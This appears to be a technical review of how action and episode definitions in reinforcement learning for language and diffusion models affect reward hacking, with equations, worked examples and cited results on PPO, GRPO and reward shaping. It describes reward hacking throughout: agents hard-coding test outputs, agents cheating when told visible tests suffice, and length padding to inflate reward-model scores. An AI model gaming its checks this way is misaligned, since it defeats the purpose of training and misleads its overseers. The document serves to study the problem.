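# How the choice of action and episode boundaries shapes reward hacking in reinforcement learning for language and diffusion models

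## Generation as a series of decisions, and what reward hacking is

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each of the model's outputs a number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Developers use this method to turn language models, which start out predicting text, into assistants, math problem solvers and agents that operate software. They also use it to steer image generators towards pictures people like. The reward rarely measures exactly what developers want, so a model can learn to raise it in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

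A written answer or a picture has no natural unit of action like a move in a board game. The designer can treat a page of text as one decision or a thousand, and must also choose when the reward arrives, which earlier decisions get credit for it, and where each episode ends. These choices might affect which flaws in the reward a model learns to exploit.

### One answer, three decision processes

Suppose a language model answers the question "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" with "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17." Language models write in tokens, chunks of text no longer than a word or so. If each number and symbol counts as one token, the answer has twelve tokens, plus a special end-of-sequence token that marks it as finished, for a total of thirteen. A checker compares the last number with 17 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

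The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. The state is the information on which the next decision depends. The action is the decision, and the policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Here the policy is the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. An episode is the stretch of decisions from the starting state to a terminal one, over which rewards add up. The return of an action is the total of the present and later rewards,

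$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov et al., 2024) treats each token as an action. The state is the question plus all the tokens so far, and the end-of-sequence token leads to a terminal state with no further reward. The example becomes an episode of thirteen actions, with a reward of 0 for each of the first twelve and 1 for the last. If each reasoning step is an action instead, the episode has two actions, "3 × 4 = 12." and then "12 + 5 = 17." with its end marker. The state before the second action is the question plus the first step. The whole answer can also be a single action, with the question as the only state. Such a one-decision episode is called a contextual bandit.

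The returns can differ across the three cases even though the text and the checker are the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the opening "3" has a return of $0.9^{12}$, about 0.28, when tokens are the actions. The first step has a return of 0.9 when steps are the actions, and the whole answer has a return of 1 when it is a single action. With $\gamma = 1$, all three returns are 1. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives $\gamma = 1$ as the normal setting for language models trained on human preferences. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that the token view and the whole-answer view are equivalent in this setting.

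Agent tasks add a larger unit, the turn, which is one complete response or tool call followed by a reply from a user, a website or a program. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to parts of an output, divides an episode into turns, turns into segments and segments into tokens. Agent episodes commonly last 10 to 100 turns or more. Unlike in the arithmetic example, the next state depends on these outside replies as well as the model's own text.

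A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of a fixed number of denoising steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to treat this as a decision process. In the first, the prompt is the state and the finished image is the only action. In the second, each denoising step is an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the reward is zero until the last step. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the same step-by-step setup. A language model can lengthen its episode by delaying the end-of-sequence token, but the image model cannot because its number of steps is fixed.

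### From reward to update

Most of the methods in this field are policy-gradient methods. They sample outputs from the current model, score them, and shift the weights so that better actions become more likely and worse ones less likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, which training is meant to increase. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move the weights and whether to move them along that direction or against it.

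The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the return itself. This gives the right update on average but is very noisy, particularly when most rewards are 0 or 1 and each update uses only a few samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return from that state, reduces the noise. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline depends only on the state and not on the action. The return minus the baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected.

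Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind much early training on human preferences, gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which predicts the return from every token position. Suppose the model has written "3 × 4 =" and the value function estimates a 0.6 chance of a correct final answer. The model then writes "11", and the estimate drops to 0.1. With no reward yet and no discounting, the one-step advantage of "11" is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and training makes that token less likely at that point. In practice, PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the one-step advantages from the current token to the end of the answer, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per token. At $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the one-step advantage fifty tokens later has about 8% of the weight of the current one. PPO can therefore give tokens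 different advantages even when the only reward comes at the end, but the accuracy of those advantages depends on how well the value function predicts the return.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If one answer in a group of four is right, the mean reward is 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The usual version then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which gives advantages of roughly 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If an answer goes wrong only at its last token, the correct tokens before it are penalized equally. Zhang considers this tolerable for single answers but increasingly uninformative for agents, where one bad tool call at turn 3 and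 dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty.

Both methods limit the size of an update. Generating text is expensive, so training often takes several gradient steps on one batch of samples, and after the first step the model is no longer the one that wrote them. The importance ratio $\rho$, the probability of an action under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, corrects for the mismatch. PPO and GRPO then maximise a clipped objective,

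$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability is more than 20% above its value at sampling time, as does a token with a negative advantage once its probability is more than 20% below that value.

A separate brake, the KL penalty, ties the model to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the form Brown and colleagues give, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes

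$$R(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the charge. The penalty keeps outputs plausible by the reference model's standards, and so limits how far the model can go in pursuit of quirks in the reward. Implementations put it in different places. PPO usually subtracts it token by token from the reward, so a run with a "terminal" reward in fact has a small reward or charge at every token. GRPO usually adds it to the loss, outside the advantage, and Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models leave it out altogether.

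### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The checker in the arithmetic example tests only the last number, so an answer reading "3 × 4 = 11. 12 + 5 = 17." would earn full reward. The checker is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, which was presumably correct arithmetic throughout. Training on human preferences uses a different proxy, a reward model that learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, and then scores new answers by itself. A process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, is also a proxy. It might catch the "11", but it makes errors of its own.

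Reward hacking means scoring high on the training reward in a way its designers did not want. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it for software agents as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". For example, a program can pass every test by storing the expected outputs and printing them back, without solving the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents built on frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. These models were already trained and were responding to an instruction, so the experiment does not show which feature of training produced the cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the same limit. In December 2026 it listed cheating in 0.8% of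 runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but the models differ in far too many ways to identify the action unit as a cause.

For images, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on the score of an aesthetics predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The images that people had rated highest were mostly artworks. When prompted with the names of common animals, the model produced naturalistic pictures before this training and artistic drawings after it. This is a hack if the goal was better photographs, because the model raised its score by switching to art, but not if the goal was striking pictures of any kind. A second experiment looks more like a hack. The reward measured how well another model's description of the image matched the prompt, and nearly all the images drifted towards a cartoon style that the reward was never meant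 to encourage. Black and colleagues suggest that the describing model may recognise cartoons more easily, or that the original training data may have mostly shown animals riding bicycles or washing dishes as cartoons, in which case the reward had no flaw to exploit. They did not test which explanation was right, and they left over-optimisation, in which a model strays too far from its starting point to be useful, for later work.

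### What "granularity" lumps together

Researchers often describe a method as "token-level", "step-level" or "sequence-level", as if it had one dial. At least six settings hide behind those words, and most of them can move independently:

- The action unit is the piece of output that counts as one decision: a token, segment, reasoning step, turn, denoising step or whole output.
- Reward can arrive once, when the output is complete, or at many points along the way. A token-level process with a single terminal reward is entirely ordinary.
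- Where there are several rewards, something has to combine them. The usual return adds them up, but it could also take the smallest. Steps scored 0.9 and 0.1 come to 1.0 by the one rule and 0.1 by the other.
- The optimisation horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count towards an action. It can be shorter than the episode. With $\gamma = 0$ in the thirteen-token example, the episode is as long as before, but only the end-of-sequence token has a return above zero.
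- Clipping and averaging have a unit of their own. If each of the thirteen tokens becomes 5% likelier, no single ratio passes a 20% limit, yet their product, the ratio for the whole answer, is about 1.89. Averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers also weights tokens differently from pooling all the tokens.
- Something must end the episode: the end-of-sequence token, a cap on length, the end of a turn or of a whole conversation. Lambert describes a failure in which answers keep running into the cap and the reward model then gives unpredictable scores to fragments unlike anything it was trained on. The remedy is to score only finished answers and penalise the rest.

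A single label is not enough to describe GRPO. Brown and colleagues class it as a method that treats the whole completion as the action, while *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether such algorithms converge, classes it as token-level. Both classifications are defensible because GRPO computes one advantage per answer but usually applies ratios and clipping to single tokens. The *SeeUPO* classification also covers two relatives of GRPO: RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others and does no clipping, and GSPO, which clips one length-adjusted ratio per answer.

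| Method | Modelling level | Source of the advantage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | Learned value function | Clipped |
| GRPO | Token | Comparison within a group | Clipped |
| RLOO | Whole response | Comparison within a group | Not clipped |
| GSPO | Whole response | Comparison within a group | Clipped |

PPO and RLOO differ in all three columns, so a difference in reward hacking between them would be weak evidence about the effect of the action unit. GRPO and GSPO differ in only one column, and within it only in the ratio and the clipping, because both give every token in an answer the same advantage.

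Most published comparisons have this problem because they compare named methods that differ in several settings. Sometimes the theory also changes several settings together. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) moves from whole responses to tokens as actions and also replaces the single reward for the response with a reward for each token, which it treats as the more important difference. A gain could come from either change. Zhang proposes a stricter standard for claims about credit assignment, in which only the credit mechanism varies and the model, data, optimiser and number of sampled outputs stay fixed.

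## When the choice of action makes no difference

Training can be exactly the same whether each token counts as an action or the whole response counts as one. When it is, the choice of action cannot affect which flaws in the reward a model learns to exploit, and any difference between two training runs must have another cause.

### Two descriptions with one gradient

A language model writes one token after another, so the probability of a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

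$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a single reward $R(x,y)$ arrives at the end. If the whole response is the action, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

If the tokens are the actions and $\gamma = 1$, the return of every token is also $R(x,y)$, because there is no other reward and this one is not discounted. The token-level gradient is therefore the right-hand side of the same equation, and the two updates are identical for every sampled response. Using a separate baseline at each token position makes individual updates differ but does not change their average. Both versions also maximise the average reward, so they have the same optimum. In agent tasks, replies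 from users or tools add their own log-probabilities to the sum, but these do not depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero.

For example, a toy model writes two-token responses using the letters A and B. It starts with A 60% of the time. After A it writes either letter with equal probability, and after B it writes a second B 25% of the time. The designers want AA, but BB exploits a flaw in the reward.

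| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.3 | 1 |
| AB | 0.3 | 0 |
| BA | 0.3 | 0 |
| BB | 0.1 | 3 |

Let $u$ be the weight that controls the first letter, so that the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-u})$. Raising $u$ increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.4 and lowers that of B at 0.6. With whole responses as actions, the gradient is $0.3 \times 1 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 3 \times 0.6 = -0.06$. With tokens as actions, responses that start with A have an average return of 0.5 and those that start with B have 0.75, so the gradient is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.75 \times 0.6 = -0.06$. In both cases, training makes A less likely and moves the model towards the exploit at the same speed.

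The KL penalty splits in the same way, because the log-ratio between two models is also a sum over tokens. Suppose the reference model writes A and B with equal probability everywhere. The log-ratio for BB is $\log(0.1/0.25) = -0.92$, which equals $\log(0.4/0.5) + \log(0.25/0.5)$, or $-0.22 - 0.69$. On average over responses, Brown and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

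The same rule splits the penalty over the steps of a denoising sequence. The optimal policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, the toy model's optimal policy writes BB 81% of the time, whichever unit counts as the action. The gradients for different choices of action match only if each token's update also includes the penalties on later tokens, as it does when the penalty is part of the reward. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead, which leaves out an early token's effect on later penalties.

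### What breaks the equivalence

Five common features of real training make the two views differ.

- Discounting multiplies the return of token $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t}$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the toy model's first-letter gradient halves to −0.03, while the second-letter gradients stay the same. If responses vary in length, the optimum can move too, because a short correct answer keeps more of its reward than a long one.
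- Rewards inside the sequence give token $t$ the return $\sum_{k \ge t} r_k$ instead of $R$. This does no harm on average if the rewards add up to $R$ and no token can alter an earlier reward, because then $\mathbb{E}[r_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})] = 0$ for $k < t$. If they add up to something else, as sums of process rewards usually do, training has a different goal.
- A biased value function can push tokens the wrong way. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, and errors in $\hat V$ only add noise. With $\lambda = 0$, it is $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$ before the last token, and the first term depends on the action. Suppose $\hat V$ is 0.25 after a first B, when the true value is 0.75. The first-letter gradient then becomes +0.06, and training moves away from the exploit because of an error.
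- Importance ratios and clipping work differently on products. The token-level update multiplies each token's gradient by its own $\rho_t$, while the response-level update multiplies them all by $\prod_t \rho_t$. These agree on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. After that, the product can pass a clipping limit that no single ratio reaches.
- Length averaging multiplies a response's gradient by $1/T$, so each token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response.

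### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Most such rewards can change the optimum, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that never does. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

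to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the return of every response to that prompt equally. The final potential can differ between responses, so it has to be zero at every terminal state. Suppose an unfinished answer to "3 × 4 + 5" has a potential of 0.5 if its first step is right. Writing "3 × 4 = 12." then adds 0.5 to the return, and finishing the answer subtracts 0.5. If the episode also ends when an answer reaches a length cap, the same subtraction has to apply there, or the model can keep the bonus by never finishing.

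With $\gamma = 1$ and full returns, shaping changes a token's return from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. This is the same as subtracting a baseline, so the average gradient does not change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. In one case from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap. A potential based on distance would have subtracted reward as the agent moved away, so a full circle would have earned no net bonus at $\gamma = 1$. A language model cannot return to an earlier state, because its state contains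 every token so far, but it can still collect a bonus repeatedly by adding more steps that earn it.

### The same optimum can produce different exploits

Real training stops long before the optimum, and it can only reinforce responses that the model samples. The toy model writes BB, the exploit, one time in ten, so a batch of four responses has a 66% chance of not containing it. Training with two methods that have the same average gradient can therefore produce the exploit at different times, or one run may end before the exploit appears. Methods with the same optimum but different average gradients can differ much more.

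Shaping can also change early learning in methods that store an estimated return, or Q-value, for each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The bonus therefore works like a different starting guess, which can steer the learner towards some actions first without changing which policy is best.

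Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, tried something similar with language models and PPO. They divided the reward model's score among the tokens using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. On HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, this lowered the average reward from 5.94 to 5.91 but raised the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 48.7% to 54.0%. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, the reward rose from 4.35 to 4.46 while the win rate fell from 57.6% to 53.8%. The reward and win rate moved in opposite directions on both datasets, but a different one rose each time, so these results do not show whether token rewards make hacking more or less likely.

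Koo and colleagues argue that their token rewards are potential-based and preserve the optimum, but that guarantee does not fully cover the training they ran. SHAP calculates each token's share of the reward from the finished response, so a later token can change an earlier token's share. PPO leaves earlier rewards out of the later token's return, so the update for that token does not account for this change. The average gradient can therefore differ from that of the original reward, even if the shares add up to the same total.

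### Feedback at every step or only at the end

Token rewards might still help a model find good responses with fewer samples. *DPO Meets PPO* proves that they can, for a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$. A learner that sees only one score per response may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. With a reward for each token, it needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries. Here $\xi$ measures how predictable the best response is, in the sense that some response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under a strong reference policy. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a length of 20 and $\xi = 4$, the learner may need about a million tries with one score per response and at most 32 with token rewards.

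In the proof, each token's reward is its log-probability under the strong policy, which the paper compares to a model like GPT-4. Once the learner can tell from the rewards that an opening is too unlikely to lead to the best response, it can discard every response that begins that way. The comparison is extreme because the learner with whole-response scores cannot generalise from one response to a similar one, whereas a language model does. The gain comes from the extra information in the rewards, not from calling tokens actions. If the strong policy preferred a flawed response, the learner would find that response just as quickly.

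Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a more favourable result for rewards that arrive only at the end. They considered offline learning, in which a fixed policy has already collected the data, and each recorded episode has a total reward but no rewards for its steps. Their method searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then hands the estimated step rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

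$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures how well the data cover the new policy $\pi$. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than the data-collecting policy to reach a given state and take a given action there. Learning from step rewards requires similar coverage, so by this measure final rewards are no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$.

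When many episodes reach the same state by different routes, it is hard for a step scored too high to cancel out one scored too low and leave the totals correct. What happens after that state does not depend on the route, so if the error before it varied between routes, the errors in the totals would vary too. Text rarely allows this check, because each state is the entire sequence so far and only one route leads to it. Jia and colleagues note that their measure of coverage then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the new model, that ratio is about 13,800. The theorem therefore guarantees little for long responses, but step rewards have the same coverage problem, so this is not a reason to prefer them.

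A dense reward can introduce a flaw even when the final checker is right. Some methods estimate step rewards by completing an answer many times from a given step and averaging the final scores. Jia and colleagues proved that using an action's Q-value, its expected return under some policy $\mu$, as the reward can change the optimal policy, while using its advantage under $\mu$ cannot.

Suppose one opening always leads to a score of 0.9, while another averages 0.2 under $\mu$ but can lead to a perfect 1. If each answer has just one more step, Q-value rewards add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for the first opening and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for the best answer from the second, so the worse answer gets the higher total. Advantages add up to $0.9 - v$ and $1 - v$, where $v$ is the value of the starting state, so they rank the answers correctly. For text, the advantage is the original reward with potential-based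 shaping, using the value of each state as its potential.

Offline results do not show how hard exploration is. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data. It gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes when a related measure of coverage is small. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from final rewards takes exponentially many samples in $d$, the number of parameters in the reward function. With a reward at each step, a number of samples proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for a given accuracy. Chen and colleagues also showed that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail, because the learner may keep collecting data that never correct the model.

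The positive results in Jia et al. and Chen et al. assume that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true reward, or a close approximation, and that the recorded rewards are correct on average. If a checker always gives full marks to "3 × 4 = 11. 12 + 5 = 17.", more data will help the learner reproduce that mistake. The theorems therefore cover how efficiently a learner can maximise a given reward, not whether step rewards or final rewards are harder to exploit.

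### How GRPO assigns credit

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on the answer's final reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that this is equivalent to using step rewards. When several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, their updates to those tokens add up. The result is the same as if GRPO had rewarded the shared opening with the average score of the answers that contain it.

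In one example, three of six answers share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The three answers with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so the opening's advantage is about −0.22 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training therefore makes this opening less likely, even though the best answer in the group starts with it.

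The proof requires one gradient step per batch, so that clipping has no effect, and a loss that pools tokens from all answers instead of averaging within each answer first. Shared openings are common in practice. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, using groups of six answers, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. A single shared token counts as an opening, so this figure alone does not show how much of an answer receives separate credit. The shared portion grew during training as the answers became more alike.

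The hidden step rewards are averages of the final reward, so they inherit the checker's flaws but do not add the errors of a separate process reward model. They can still affect which high-scoring answers a model learns. Sullivan and Koller had a small language model choose left or right four times. One path gave a reward of 1, the other paths with the same first move gave −1, and the rest gave 0.7. GRPO found the best path early in training but never produced it during the last 50 steps in any of five runs. A modified version, λ-GRPO, produced it 75% of the time. λ-GRPO uses the same action unit and rewards, but divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share the opening up to that token. An exploit could be just as hard for GRPO to learn if most answers with the same opening score badly.

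Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, interpret GRPO's equal credit very differently. They argue that the token-level decision process is really a contextual bandit, because each state is the list of earlier actions, each action determines the next state, the reward comes at the end, and all tokens share it equally. On this view, GRPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. It samples answers, checks them, and makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

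They tested a version of that simpler procedure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with the simpler method, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO. The gaps were larger in other experiments. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% with the simpler method and 71.4% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K was also tested on MATH-500, which is harder, and scored 49.4% with the simpler method and 34.0% with GRPO. The experiments measured accuracy, not reward hacking.

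Samineni and colleagues also argue that GRPO's answers grow longer because length averaging weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under the simpler method trained on both right and wrong answers, but not when training used only right ones.

The bandit argument follows from the equivalence between tokens and whole responses, so it holds under the same conditions. The procedure is still reinforcement learning, since raising the probability of right answers and lowering that of wrong ones is a policy-gradient update. The argument is also consistent with Sullivan and Koller's proof, because an update that gives every token in an answer equal credit can still treat shared openings differently once it adds up several answers. The argument does not carry over unchanged to agents that receive outside replies, because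 such an agent cannot choose its whole transcript in advance.

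## Tokens, segments, sentences or whole responses in preference training

When the only reward comes at the end of a response, treating each token or the whole response as an action need not change training. In preference training, though, researchers who change the unit usually also train a new reward model. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one for each of four units: whole responses, sentences, tokens and "segments", which are short runs of tokens that belong together. All four runs used PPO and started from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini Instruct model.

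### How segments get their rewards

A language model is usually fairly sure how a phrase will continue and less sure what comes after it. Yin and colleagues use this to find the boundaries. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. A new segment starts at token $y_i$ whenever the entropy at that point exceeds a cutoff:

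$$H\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big) > c_{\text{ent}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25 gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average, and the main Phi3-mini run used 1.75. Yin and colleagues built the token baseline with a cutoff of 0, which makes every token a segment, and the whole-response baseline with a cutoff of 1,000, which makes the response one segment. The sentence baseline instead cuts at punctuation, including commas and colons, and at line breaks, so many of its "sentences" are clauses that may be no longer than the segments.

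People had compared only whole responses, so no segment had a label of its own. The reward model therefore gives each segment a score $r(s_t, a_t)$ and averages the scores over the $T$ segments of a response:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t), \qquad P(y^w \text{ preferred to } y^l) = \sigma\big(e(x,y^w) - e(x,y^l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, and training raises that probability for the responses people chose.

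PPO then maximises the sum of the segment scores, not their average, which affects response length. Suppose the reward model gives good segments 1 and weak ones 0. Adding 2 to every score leaves the differences between averages unchanged, so the preference data fit both versions equally well. But in the second version every extra weak segment adds 2 to the return, so the policy can increase its return by padding. If the scores were −1 and −2 instead, every extra segment would lower the return, and the best policy might be to stop early. A whole-response reward does not have this problem, because a constant shifts every response's reward equally.

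Normalisation settles the level. The usual method subtracts one mean from all rewards and divides by one standard deviation. Yin and colleagues found that this suits segments badly because opening segments, such as greetings, tend to score low, so a single mean would punish every polite opening. They fitted the mean and standard deviation as functions of relative position $p = t/T$:

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

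The method then adjusts each segment's reward relative to what is normal at that point in a response. Finally, it splits the reward evenly among the segment's tokens and passes the result to an off-the-shelf PPO routine. The "action definition" therefore affects how the reward model learns to score text and how reward is distributed more than it affects the unit of PPO's updates.

### Longer answers and better answers

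AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge model compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in length.

| Action definition | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 |
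| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 |

The sentence-level run looks like length exploitation. Its answers were 21% longer than those from whole-response training, and its raw win rate was almost 4 points higher, but its length-controlled win rate was 1.5 points lower. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats this kind of bias as reward hacking when a reward model gives higher scores to longer outputs that are no more helpful.

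The segment run improved on both measures, with answers only 4% longer than the whole-response run's. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, it had the highest win rate of the four runs (34.0%), and its answers were shorter than those of the whole-response and sentence runs.

The evidence against sentence-level training is weaker than the pattern suggests. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 27% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each judgment is a win or a loss, so a drop of 1.5 points could be chance. Sentence-level training improved the length-controlled win rate by almost 7 points over the starting model, so padding explains at most part of its gain. Yin and colleagues tested sentence-level training on only one model.

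### Swapping the reward models

Each action definition had its own reward model, so the four runs maximised four different proxies. Two mixed runs help separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of how training uses it. In one, the whole-response reward model scored every segment. In the other, the segment reward model gave a single score at the end of the response, averaged over its segments.

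| Reward model | Reward during PPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Once, at the end | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 |
| Segment | Once, at the end | 27.15 | 28.20 | 2,079 |
| Whole response | Every segment | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 |
| Segment | Every segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 |

The two reward models gave almost the same results with one reward at the end, but gave the best and the worst run in the table with a reward for every segment. The outcome therefore depends on the combination of reward model and reward placement.

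Responses probably collapsed to 691 characters, less than half the starting length, because the mixed run applied the whole-response reward model to unfinished text. That reward model had learned only from scores at the end of finished responses, so its training did not constrain the level of its scores for unfinished text. If those scores were mostly below zero, each further segment would lower the return, and the language model could get a higher return by stopping early. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results on other benchmarks fit it better than they fit a general breakdown in the model's abilities. For example, the model still solved 81.0% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 81.6% before training.

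Short answers can be an exploit too. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) reports that as models trained to answer questions about images earned more accuracy reward, their answers became shorter and often incomplete. The 691-character run would be a hack in the same sense only if its training reward rose, which can't be checked because Yin and colleagues list only benchmark results.

Length also moved a great deal when the action unit and the reward model both stayed the same. Yin and colleagues tried three ways of spreading a segment's reward over its tokens:

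| Spreading of the segment's reward | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid once, zero for the other tokens | 25.98 | 34.53 | 2,666 |
| Repeated in full for every token | 26.34 | 23.48 | 1,795 |
| Split evenly | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 |

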